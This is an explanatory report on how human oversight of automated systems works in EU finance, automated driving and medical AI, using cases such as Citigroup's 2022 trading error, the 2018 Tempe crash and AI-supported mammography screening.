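At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were "hard blocks", which a trader cannot override, but most were "soft blocks", and the system let the trader override all of these with one click, without reading them. A warning about the total size might have helped, but it was at the bottom of the list and showed only a message that the software could not find the value. A second box then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

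Machines stopped most of the orders. Hard blocks removed $248 billion, and the trading system rejected another $7 billion because of missing data and closed markets. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm meant to spread the sales over the day. As it began to sell, other automatic controls suspended orders worth $163 billion, but another $24.6 billion could still trade.

The human monitoring failed almost completely. Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46 the system generated 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not pass the alerts on. Staff there called other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. The independent monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation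 Authority, the UK's banking supervisor. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had found the mistake. At 09:07 the trader checked the firm's exposure to share prices. The client's trade should have left the firm about $1 billion "long", meaning it would gain if prices rose. Instead the firm was $800 million "short", meaning it would gain if prices fell, and the short position was growing rapidly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10:30.

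In those 14 minutes the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which cost it $48 million. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% as it sold. Treasury & Risk's *Five Minute Flash Crash Hits Nordic Equity Markets* (2022) reported that Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8% in five minutes before recovering most of the loss.

The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million, both under UK rules. They criticised the firm's trading limits as much as its people. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total value of a set of orders since 2013, with a threshold of $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident. Another control suspended trading in a share if its price moved by more than a set percentage. Citigroup raised that percentage from 5%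 to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020 and did not review it until after the incident. Its internal auditors had also warned in 2020 that nobody was monitoring whether traders overrode soft blocks appropriately.

In the EU, BaFin also fined Citigroup's German arm €12.975 million for lacking effective controls on its algorithmic trading, as it announced in *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024). RTTNews' *BaFin Imposes Administrative Fine On Citigroup Global Markets Europe* (2024) reported that the German arm had outsourced its monitoring to the London firm. ESMA considers that outsourcing does not change a firm's legal responsibility.

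### Why the rule needs both

All 284 of Citigroup's alerts arrived within six seconds, early enough for a trained person who recognised them to cancel the orders well before 09:10. The firm had left a post on the monitoring team empty for a year, so better staffing would probably have reduced the loss. But a $4 billion limit would have prevented it even with nobody monitoring. Orders can move faster than anyone can react, so only a limit applied before an order is sent can reliably protect against the first few seconds of an error.

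However, a limit protects only against errors that someone anticipated, and only if they chose the right number. Citigroup's hard block on single orders was $2 billion, which let through hundreds of orders that were far too large. After the incident, the firm cut it to $250 million. A limit that is too strict may stop sensible trades, especially in a volatile market. People have to set the limits, revise them, and notice errors that stay just below them. The trader found the error by knowing roughly what the firm's position should have been. None of the alerts had led anyone else to check the position.

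The speed of the algorithm also determines how useful a person can be. Citigroup's orders were so large that executing them immediately could have been disastrous, but the algorithm spread them over the day and had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader intervened. Knight's router had no mechanism to slow its orders in this way.

Exchanges have automatic limits of their own. Nasdaq Stockholm halts trading in a share if its price moves too far from its last price or the day's opening price, as BloombergQuint's *Citi's Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* explained after the crash. Euronews (2022) reported that ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, saw the crash as another example of how central such halts are and suggested discussing their design. The halts protect the market as a whole, but only after prices have moved, so ESMA expects trading firms not to rely solely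 on the exchanges' limits.

### ESMA's guidance and its treatment of AI

After the Nordic crash, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms limit their orders. In 2024 they found that most firms had suitable controls, but practices varied and were not always robust. The 2026 briefing, which was partly a response to these findings, gives national regulators non-binding guidance on what to look for.

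Several of its recommendations address weaknesses like those at Citigroup. A block that a trader or trading desk can override does not count as a hard block. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, and suggests that overriding one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Having to retype 58 million might have helped the Citigroup trader notice that it was in the wrong field. Repeated soft blocks should also alert the monitoring staff. When an algorithm divides a large order into small ones, firms should check both the original order and the running total, because each small order may look harmless.

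Neither MiFID II nor the 2017 regulation specifically mentions AI, and ESMA mostly applies the existing rules to it. ESMA observes that some firms use neural networks, reinforcement learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. It expects firms to consider the risks of these signals when setting their limits. The annual self-assessment should cover the use of AI, and firms must be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

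An AI model can change considerably between annual reviews. ESMA considers it good practice to retest an algorithm after retraining a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. A change in the model is therefore a reason for review even when the annual review is not yet due. During trading hours, the timing of monitoring is the same as for any other algorithm.

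## Automated driving: drivers who must take over and remote supervisors

EU law gives people two main roles in automated driving. In a car with an automated lane keeping system, the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals. In a driverless vehicle, a remote supervisor can approve a manoeuvre or order a stop but does not drive. Neither has to watch continuously, because the vehicle must be able to stop safely by itself if nobody responds. Vehicle law relies much more on the machine than the rules for trading firms, which require both automatic limits and staff who monitor all trading.

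The AI Act leaves the requirements for road vehicles to vehicle law, so Article 14 does not bind them directly.

### The driver as fallback

The EU applies UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems. These systems steer, accelerate and brake on motorways. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, the original rules took effect in January 2021 and covered speeds of up to 60 km/h, and amendments in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h. While the system is on, it performs the driving task instead of the driver, according to the UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

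With ordinary driver assistance, by contrast, the driver must keep supervising, because the systems covered by UN Regulation 171, in the version on EUR-Lex, perform only part of the driving task. A paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, explains that drivers who turn away from the road while using only an assistance system may still be acting negligently.

A driver using a lane keeping system must remain available. Under Regulation 157, the car must prompt them to take over if they leave the seat or unbuckle the seat belt. It also monitors for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two such signs in the past 30 seconds, it must warn the driver, and after 15 seconds of unanswered warnings it must prompt them to take over. These checks test only whether the driver could respond, so someone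 watching a film would pass them even though they may be unaware of what is happening on the road.

The regulation calls the request to take over a "transition demand". The car issues one when it approaches a situation it cannot handle, such as the end of the motorway. Some of these situations are unplanned, and a draft Indian standard for the same kind of system, from the vehicle-testing body ARAI, gives roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings as examples. According to UNECE, the UN commission responsible for the regulation, the car must suspend any on-board display the driver was using for something other than driving as soon as it issues the demand.

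The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond, and must make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request started, though it may begin immediately after a severe failure. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds and then needs another nine seconds to stop at that rate. If another car suddenly cuts in, the system has to brake or swerve by itself because there is no time to ask a person.

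### How well people take over and keep watch

Drivers in experiments usually react in well under ten seconds. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies that reported average takeover times. The mean was 2.72 seconds, but the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Since each figure is an average for a group, some individual drivers took even longer.

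Drivers reacted faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a device such as a phone. Some of the longest times may therefore come from people who saw no need to hurry. A fast response is not always a good one, because takeover time typically measures only when a driver first steers, brakes or takes the wheel. A driver could do that within two seconds without yet having noticed a motorcycle beside them.

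These studies mostly test people who respond to a request. Noticing a rare problem without being prompted is harder, especially after a long wait. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) reports a similar decline among people who supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They became slower and less reliable at detecting hazards. Passive monitoring is therefore a weak safeguard even when the person is trying to do it well.

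### The Tempe crash, 2018

The best-known failure of this safeguard happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was driving itself, and a single operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board described its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

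The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, so it could not predict her path correctly. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed the system to wait one second before reacting, partly to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The operator therefore heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

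The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the crash. The board named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the collision or reduced its severity. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had cut operators from two per car to one a few months earlier, and managers rarely reviewed recordings of operators at work.

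In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator had working controls and enough time to use them, so this is not a clear case of the "liability sponge" that Fink describes. But Uber relied almost entirely on one person's attention to protect against mistakes by an experimental system, and did little to check that the person was paying attention. The driver's attention is less critical in a car under Regulation 157, because the car must be able to brake in an emergency and to stop if the driver does not respond.

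### Driverless vehicles under EU law

EU rules for driverless vehicles remove the need for a driver to take over. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets technical requirements for vehicles such as shuttles in a defined area, lorries on a fixed route and cars that park themselves. Some of these vehicles also have a manual mode, but they can change modes only at a standstill, so nobody has to take over while the vehicle is moving.

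A manufacturer can choose whether to include a "remote intervention operator" in its safety concept. This person can deactivate the system, request a stop, change the route or help passengers. When the vehicle is standing still, they can confirm a manoeuvre the system proposes. After an emergency stop, they can request that it move to a better location at up to 6 km/h. The system performs the driving task throughout, and the operator "shall not drive".

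The original text uses time scales to explain the division of labour between the system and the operator. It describes steering and braking as taking milliseconds and lane choice and overtaking as taking seconds, and it requires the system to perform all of them. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) replaced these time scales with definitions by task, but the functions still belong to the system. The operator mostly makes decisions that can wait until the vehicle has stopped.

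The vehicle must recognise when a fault prevents it from driving or when it reaches the limits of its approved conditions, for example because of heavy rain. It must then stop in the safest possible place. It may move off again only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the problem is gone, so a manufacturer can leave people out of the decision to resume driving. Passengers must also be able to request a stop and, if there is a remote operator, call them. The operator needs cameras that show the inside of the vehicle and its surroundings.

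The vehicle must log every request to the operator and every operator input, each with a time accurate to within one second. After an accident, an investigator could use the log to see whether the operator asked for a stop before or after the collision.

France is stricter about manufacturers that depend on remote staff. According to DGITM (2024), the French transport ministry's infrastructure and mobility department, the safety demonstration must include remote intervention if safe operation relies on it. France also distinguishes between operators who intervene and supervisors who check that the operators follow the procedures.

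Since 2022, the EU has capped registrations of most of these vehicles at 1,500 per type per year. The 2026 amendment prepares for lifting this cap, starting with automated parking at up to 30 km/h. One of its tests checks that someone outside a moving vehicle can override or deactivate the parking system.

### Technical supervision in Germany

The EU regulation governs the approval of driving systems and lets member states decide how driverless vehicles operate on their roads. Germany had already passed a law in 2021. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) calls it the first national framework for "level four" vehicles, which can drive without a human fallback, but only under certain conditions. In Germany, they need an approved operating area.

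German law requires a human supervisor for such a vehicle. The Road Traffic Act defines "technical supervision" as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve its manoeuvres. This person cannot steer remotely, because all steering comes from the vehicle itself, according to the German government's *Bringing autonomous driving into the realm of practice*.

Suppose a parked van blocks a shuttle's lane and the only way past is across a solid white line. The law, as quoted by Fischer (2025) of the German Aerospace Center, says that a vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic rules must first put itself into a minimal-risk state. It then proposes possible manoeuvres to the supervisor. Under the wording in a 2021 Bundestag committee document, the supervisor assesses the alternative manoeuvre and clears the vehicle to perform it. The shuttle then drives around the van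 by itself.

In Baum and Laux's terms, the supervisor is in the loop when they release a manoeuvre, because the shuttle cannot pass the van without their approval. They are on the loop when they deactivate a vehicle that would otherwise keep driving. The vehicle must report problems early enough for the supervisor to respond, and the supervisor must then act promptly, but the law does not require them to watch the vehicle continuously.

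| | Driver under UN Regulation 157 | Remote operator under EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Technical supervisor in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a person required? | Yes, in the driver's seat | Only if the safety concept includes one | Yes |
| When do they usually act? | When the car asks them to take over | When the vehicle or a passenger asks for help | When the vehicle reports a problem or proposes a manoeuvre |
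| What can they do? | Drive | Request a stop or confirm a manoeuvre at a standstill | Deactivate the vehicle or release a manoeuvre |
| What if they do not respond? | The car slows to a stop | The vehicle still has to reach a safe stop | The vehicle still has to reach a minimal-risk state |

Besides safety, Germany had a legal reason for requiring a supervisor. Slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) present technical supervision as a way to comply with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which assumes that vehicles have drivers. The same slides rule out remote driving, but Germany has since begun a separate trial of it, which runs from December 2025 to November 2030. *Automated Driving Roles* notes that a person who steers a vehicle remotely under the trial's rules counts as its driver, unlike a technical supervisor.

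### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Neither the EU regulation nor the German act sets a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. The available figures come mainly from American robotaxi companies. In November 2023 Cruise, which then ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 vehicles. A car asked for help every four or five miles and spent 2–4% of the time receiving it. At those rates, assistants would be busy for between 30% and 80% of their shift.

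Waymo, the largest American operator, told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any one time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, although some of the cars would have been parked or charging. The companies may count requests differently, so the figures do not prove that Waymo's assistants have a lighter workload per car. At either ratio, the assistants could not continuously watch every vehicle.

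An average ratio is also a poor guide to emergencies that affect many vehicles at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent an assistant a request to confirm this. Waymo later said that a surge in these requests had caused delays, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. A safety test on one vehicle would miss this problem, because each car could stop safely on its own. A sector rule could require companies to show that they have enough staff for a peak in requests.

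### The UN's 2026 rules

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. One of them, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force but could take effect at the end of January 2027. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

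The new rules cover both systems that need a "fallback user" and systems that do not. *Automated Driving Roles* explains that a fallback user must be inside the vehicle, correctly seated and able to drive, and must be touching the steering control before the system finishes switching off. A person in a control room cannot fill this role. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the system must confirm that the user is ready before it hands over control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if the user does not respond. Regulation 157 takes broadly the same approach.

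The rules are much vaguer about remote supervisors. They refer to remote activities 19 times but define only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, which summarises a proposal to define the other terms in a later version. According to an earlier draft of the accompanying guidance, the experts had not agreed on definitions. A proposed replacement in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes remote intervention as help with tactical decisions while the system keeps performing the whole driving task. This description would match the EU's approach but does not specify how quickly a person should respond or how many vehicles they may supervise.

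Manufacturers also have to report cases in which a system needed remote interaction to get through a situation. These reports could eventually provide the missing data on how often people step in. However, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary, the experts chose not to give guidance on this item, so one company might count every confirmation and another only the cases where a car was stuck. The next round of amendments could settle this, but GlobalAutoRegs lists the deadline for final proposals as January 2029. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the new rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive proof that the technology is safe.

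### Objections to relying on a safe stop

Regulators have replaced constant watching with a vehicle that can reach a safe state on its own and a person who responds to its requests. The evidence on vigilance supports this approach, but it depends on the vehicle detecting that something is wrong. Uber's system in Tempe tracked an object for more than five seconds without identifying the danger. A remote supervisor who waited for alerts would have learned about the pedestrian, Herzberg, no earlier than the operator did. EU law tries to reduce this risk through tests before approval and monitoring of vehicles in service, but neither protects a pedestrian when the system makes an error that has not been found before.

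Pulling over to stop can also cause harm. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. It would have been much safer for the car to stay still until a person had looked at the camera images, although pulling over is a sensible default after many collisions.

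The EU regulation only partly addresses this problem. After an accident, a vehicle must aim to stop and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. It may resume normal operation only once its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that it is safe. The vehicle can therefore perform the manoeuvre, and may then resume normal operation, without an operator's approval. A stricter rule could require a vehicle to stay still after any collision with a person until an operator approves further movement. The delay would rarely matter, and the operator would answer a specific question instead of watching hours of uneventful video.

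Industry groups object that Germany still requires too much human involvement. Bitkom's *Gesetz zum autonomen Fahren & Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2021), a response from Germany's digital industry association to the draft law, opposed forcing a vehicle into a minimal-risk state whenever it loses its radio connection and requiring that supervisors be able to deactivate it at any time. The first objection is partly justified, since a shuttle that can drive safely on its own might have to stop in a tunnel just because the signal is weak. But without a connection nobody can deactivate the shuttle remotely or help its passengers, so a better rule might let it continue to the next suitable stopping place.

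In *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung (AFGBV) des BMDV* (2022), the association Bitkom also criticised the qualifications that the draft operating rules required. It argued that staff who help to monitor large fleets do not need a completed technical or academic education, and that requiring one would make hiring harder without improving safety. It gave no test results for the safety claim. Still, a diploma is weak evidence that someone can judge a blocked road from a few camera images, and a practical test of that task would be more relevant.

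Germany's move from trials to regular driverless operation had stalled by February 2026, according to Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026). The association wants rules that are more practical and cheaper to follow, which would benefit its members. The slow progress does not show that the supervision rules are the main obstacle.

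## Medical AI: reading scans and dosing insulin

Medical AI products differ widely in when a person checks their output, although the same EU device law covers most of them. A radiologist usually reads an AI-assisted brain scan before the report goes out, but an insulin pump adjusts its wearer's dose all night without anyone approving each change. At least one product can report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist opening the image. The law sets deadlines for manufacturers to report problems but does not specify how often hospitals must check the systems they use.

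### Confirming each result

In assisted reading, software analyses a scan and a radiologist decides what the report says. Gaube and colleagues give the example of brain-scan software that highlights suspected bleeding, estimates how likely it is, drafts wording for the report and moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's list. The radiologist can ignore all of this, and the report becomes final only when they sign it.

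The signature protects patients against a wrong report, but it comes too late to correct a scan's place in the queue. If the software misses a bleed, the scan may wait behind less urgent ones, and the patient loses treatment time before anyone has looked at the image. A hospital could reduce this risk by setting a maximum wait for every emergency scan, regardless of its score.

In the same example, senior radiologists and safety staff review results across many patients weekly or monthly, with extra reviews after an incident, a sudden change in performance or a software update. They look for signs such as a jump in alerts or a cluster of cases in which radiologists disagreed with the software. These reviews depend on good records, and a hospital that sends its night scans to an outside company may have no comparable data for those hours, because the company may use a different AI system.

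### Do doctors notice the mistakes?

A signature adds little if the radiologist would have accepted any suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues that the EDPS cites, measured how much incorrect suggestions misled 27 radiologists. The researchers prepared the suggestions and presented them as the output of an AI system. Each one was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

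When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group chose correctly in 19.8% of cases, the moderately experienced in 24.8%, and even the very experienced in only 45.5%.

These percentages do not apply directly to a clinic. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, which no hospital would accept from a real product, and no patient depended on the answers. Software has also improved since 2023, although rarer errors could be harder to notice.

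Working with AI may also make doctors worse at the task they are supposed to check. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

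This was an observational study, so busier schedules or a different mix of patients could explain part of the drop. It covered 19 experienced doctors over a short period and cannot show whether the drop would last or how quickly practice would reverse it. Still, it suggests that checking an overseer's competence only once may not be enough. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to choose competent people, but sets no date for retesting them.

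A clinic could schedule regular examinations without AI and track each doctor's detection rate. Patients in those examinations would lose the benefit of AI, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the fields with the strongest evidence that AI helps. Practice on recorded examinations would avoid this problem, although it may not train the same skills.

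### Triage: one reader or two

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a radiologist may interpret hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer, and programmes are short of radiologists. Triage uses AI to decide which mammograms a second radiologist also reads.

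The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial whose main results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

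A person therefore still read every woman's mammogram before she received her result. But the total amount of reading fell by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that summarises an earlier analysis of the trial. If each mammogram normally gets two readings, a 44% cut leaves an average of about 1.1, so roughly nine in ten women had a single reader.

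Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the control group. This difference was statistically significant, and the rate of false alarms was the same in both groups. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

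That is 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of 20% or more. It narrowly did so, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

The higher detection rate may also have a drawback. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and finding more of them, known as overdiagnosis, raises the detection rate without helping anyone. According to the position paper, the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. But overdiagnosis could also produce more small tumours that have not spread, so longer follow-up is needed to settle the question. There were fewer invasive interval cancers with AI (75) than without it (89), which suggests a benefit, but the trial reported these numbers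 only descriptively.

The trial is good evidence that the number of people who check each result is a poor measure of how well oversight protects patients. It cannot separate the benefit of choosing which scans get a second reader from the benefit of marking the images, because the AI group had both. It also did not test removing the last human reader.

No one checks the individual scores, so if a cancer receives a score of 4, no second radiologist looks at the image to see whether the score was too low. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some idea of the risk. It tested two versions of the software, including the one used in the Swedish trial, on past Norwegian mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had caught, and the newer version to 93.5%. Both gave the top score to only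 about 45% of the cancers that appeared later as interval cancers. Under the Swedish rule, the rest of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader, although a second reader might not have helped if the cancer was not yet visible.

The comparison also shows that a software update can change which mammograms get two readers, even if the hospital keeps its rule of "two readers for a score of 10". A hospital should therefore recheck the threshold after each update. It could also send a random sample of lower-scoring mammograms to a second radiologist to find some missed cancers without waiting up to two years for symptoms.

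Another arrangement keeps the AI out of the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the software's score exceeded a set limit, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The initial readers could not copy the software's mistakes because they reached their own answers first, which is a remedy that Sterz and colleagues discuss. However, this arrangement saves no reading time, and saving time is a major reason programmes want AI.

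### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that autonomously issues final reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists read the rest. People choose the confidence threshold beforehand and can audit the software's reports later, but nobody checks them before they take effect.

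In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran AI software on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals and compared its results with those of specialist radiologists. The software correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it could have taken over about 8% of all reports. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, a sensitivity of 99.1%.

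That figure may understate the risk to a patient whose X-ray nobody reads. The software would have cleared 130 images, and 10 of them, or one in 13, were abnormal. The share was this high partly because most of these hospital patients had something wrong with them. It should be lower among healthier patients. Only one of the ten was critical. The radiologists' original reports had missed far more abnormalities than the software did, perhaps partly because radiologists leave out minor or familiar findings. The study was retrospective, so no patient's treatment depended on the software.

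A hospital that uses such a system has to audit the cleared images, and a small sample will detect only gross failures. Suppose the system misses a serious disease in one of every 1,000 X-rays it clears. A monthly audit of 100 images has about a 90% chance of containing none of these cases, and the auditors could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the system is working well. A larger sample, or a search for patients who returned with a serious diagnosis after a "normal" report, would be more informative. Both take some of the time the hospital hoped to save.

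### Insulin doses while the patient sleeps

Automated insulin delivery systems adjust doses too often for a person to approve each decision. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin day and night. Too much can cause seizures or loss of consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. In a hybrid closed-loop system, a sensor measures glucose, an algorithm predicts how it will change, and a pump adjusts the background dose. Many sensors send a reading every five minutes, which allows up to 288 adjustments a day.

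Larger doses for meals still depend on the user, who estimates the carbohydrates and starts the dose. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user is in the loop for meal doses and on the loop for the background dose.

Gaube and colleagues filled in an oversight template for insulin delivery. In it, the real-time overseer is usually the patient, and sometimes a parent or a school nurse. The overseer can accept a recommended dose, give a different one, change the target, check the sensor with a finger-prick test or switch off the automation. The template describes the monitoring as continuous, several times an hour through displays and alerts.

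This cannot be literally true at night, when the system often runs while the patient sleeps. An alarm that grows louder can wake them, but if they sleep through it, the limits in the software have to protect them. The patient is in much the same position as the driver of a car with automated lane keeping, except that the problem that triggered the alarm may also have made the patient unconscious.

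Stopping an insulin pump is not always safe. Insulin already in the body keeps working for hours, so stopping the pump cannot undo an overdose, and a long interruption can cause ketoacidosis. For an insulin pump, the "safe state" in Article 14 of the AI Act probably means a preset dose or manual control, with a clear warning to the user.

False alarms are another difficulty. Lying on the sensor during sleep can make it show a glucose level lower than the real one. The pump may then reduce insulin that the body needs, and the alarm wakes someone who does not have low blood sugar. If this happens often, people may start to ignore the alarm. Users can compare the reading with symptoms such as shakiness or sweating, but Gaube and colleagues warn that automation may make people less vigilant or mask the symptoms.

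Clinicians typically review the data every three months, and sooner after a reported safety incident. The system can adjust insulin 288 times a day, or about 26,000 times between reviews, so clinicians look at summaries, such as how long glucose stayed within the target range. If a setting causes low blood sugar at three every morning, for example, they can change it. Engineers at the manufacturer look for faults that affect many users and send out software updates.

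Three months is a long time to wait for a correction if the patient does not report the problem. Since many pumps upload their data, a rule could require the software to notify the clinic after, for example, two severe lows in a week. The clinic would need staff to answer these messages, and an overly sensitive threshold would give clinicians the same alarm fatigue that patients experience.

### What the manufacturer must report, and when

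Gaube and colleagues describe no compliance layer for the insulin example. Much of that work falls under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation. It sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Closed-loop insulin systems are in class III, and ChestLink is in class IIb. Manufacturers must collect and analyse data on a device throughout its lifetime and meet these deadlines:

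| What the manufacturer reports or updates | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious threat to public health | Immediately, within 2 days at most |
| Death or unexpected serious deterioration in health | Immediately once it suspects a link to the device, within 10 days at most |
| Other serious incidents | Immediately once a link is reasonably possible, within 15 days at most |
| Safety report for class IIb and III devices | At least once a year |
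| Safety report for class IIa devices | At least every two years |
| Surveillance report for class I devices | When necessary |

For class III devices, a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products, must review the safety report.

The deadlines for reporting incidents run from when the manufacturer becomes aware of the incident or threat. A manufacturer may learn within hours that an insulin pump has given an overdose. If software misses a cancer, the patient may not find out for two years, and perhaps nobody will then connect the missed cancer with the software. The regulation requires member states to encourage doctors and patients to report suspected incidents, but gives doctors and patients no deadline.

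Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents and expected side effects, if it could make the device's risks unacceptable. They choose the statistical method and the observation period and record both in their surveillance plan. Tracking these trends could reveal a gradual decline in the device's performance that no single case would show, but a manufacturer that chooses a long observation period may find it late.

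A proposed revision would lengthen these intervals. According to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, manufacturers of class IIb and III devices would update their safety reports every two years after the first year. They would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in November that the European Parliament would vote on the proposal in December.

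A two-year interval is easier to defend for a hip implant, which stays the same, than for software that may go through several versions in that time. Reviewing AI after each significant update would be more useful than either the current interval or the proposed one.

### How the AI Act fits in

The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how device law and the AI Act are meant to complement each other. The group represents national regulators, and its guidance is not binding. The Act's high-risk duties start for medical devices in August 2028, unless the EU first adopts proposals to stop the Act from applying directly to these devices.

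Medical AI is high-risk under the Act if a notified body has to assess it, which includes everything in class IIa or above. Systems that a hospital develops and uses only internally are exempt from that assessment if they meet certain conditions, so they are not high-risk. A hospital could therefore build its own scan reader without having to meet Article 14, but a company selling the same software would have to comply. The Medical Device Coordination Group acknowledges that in-house systems carry risks and promises more guidance.

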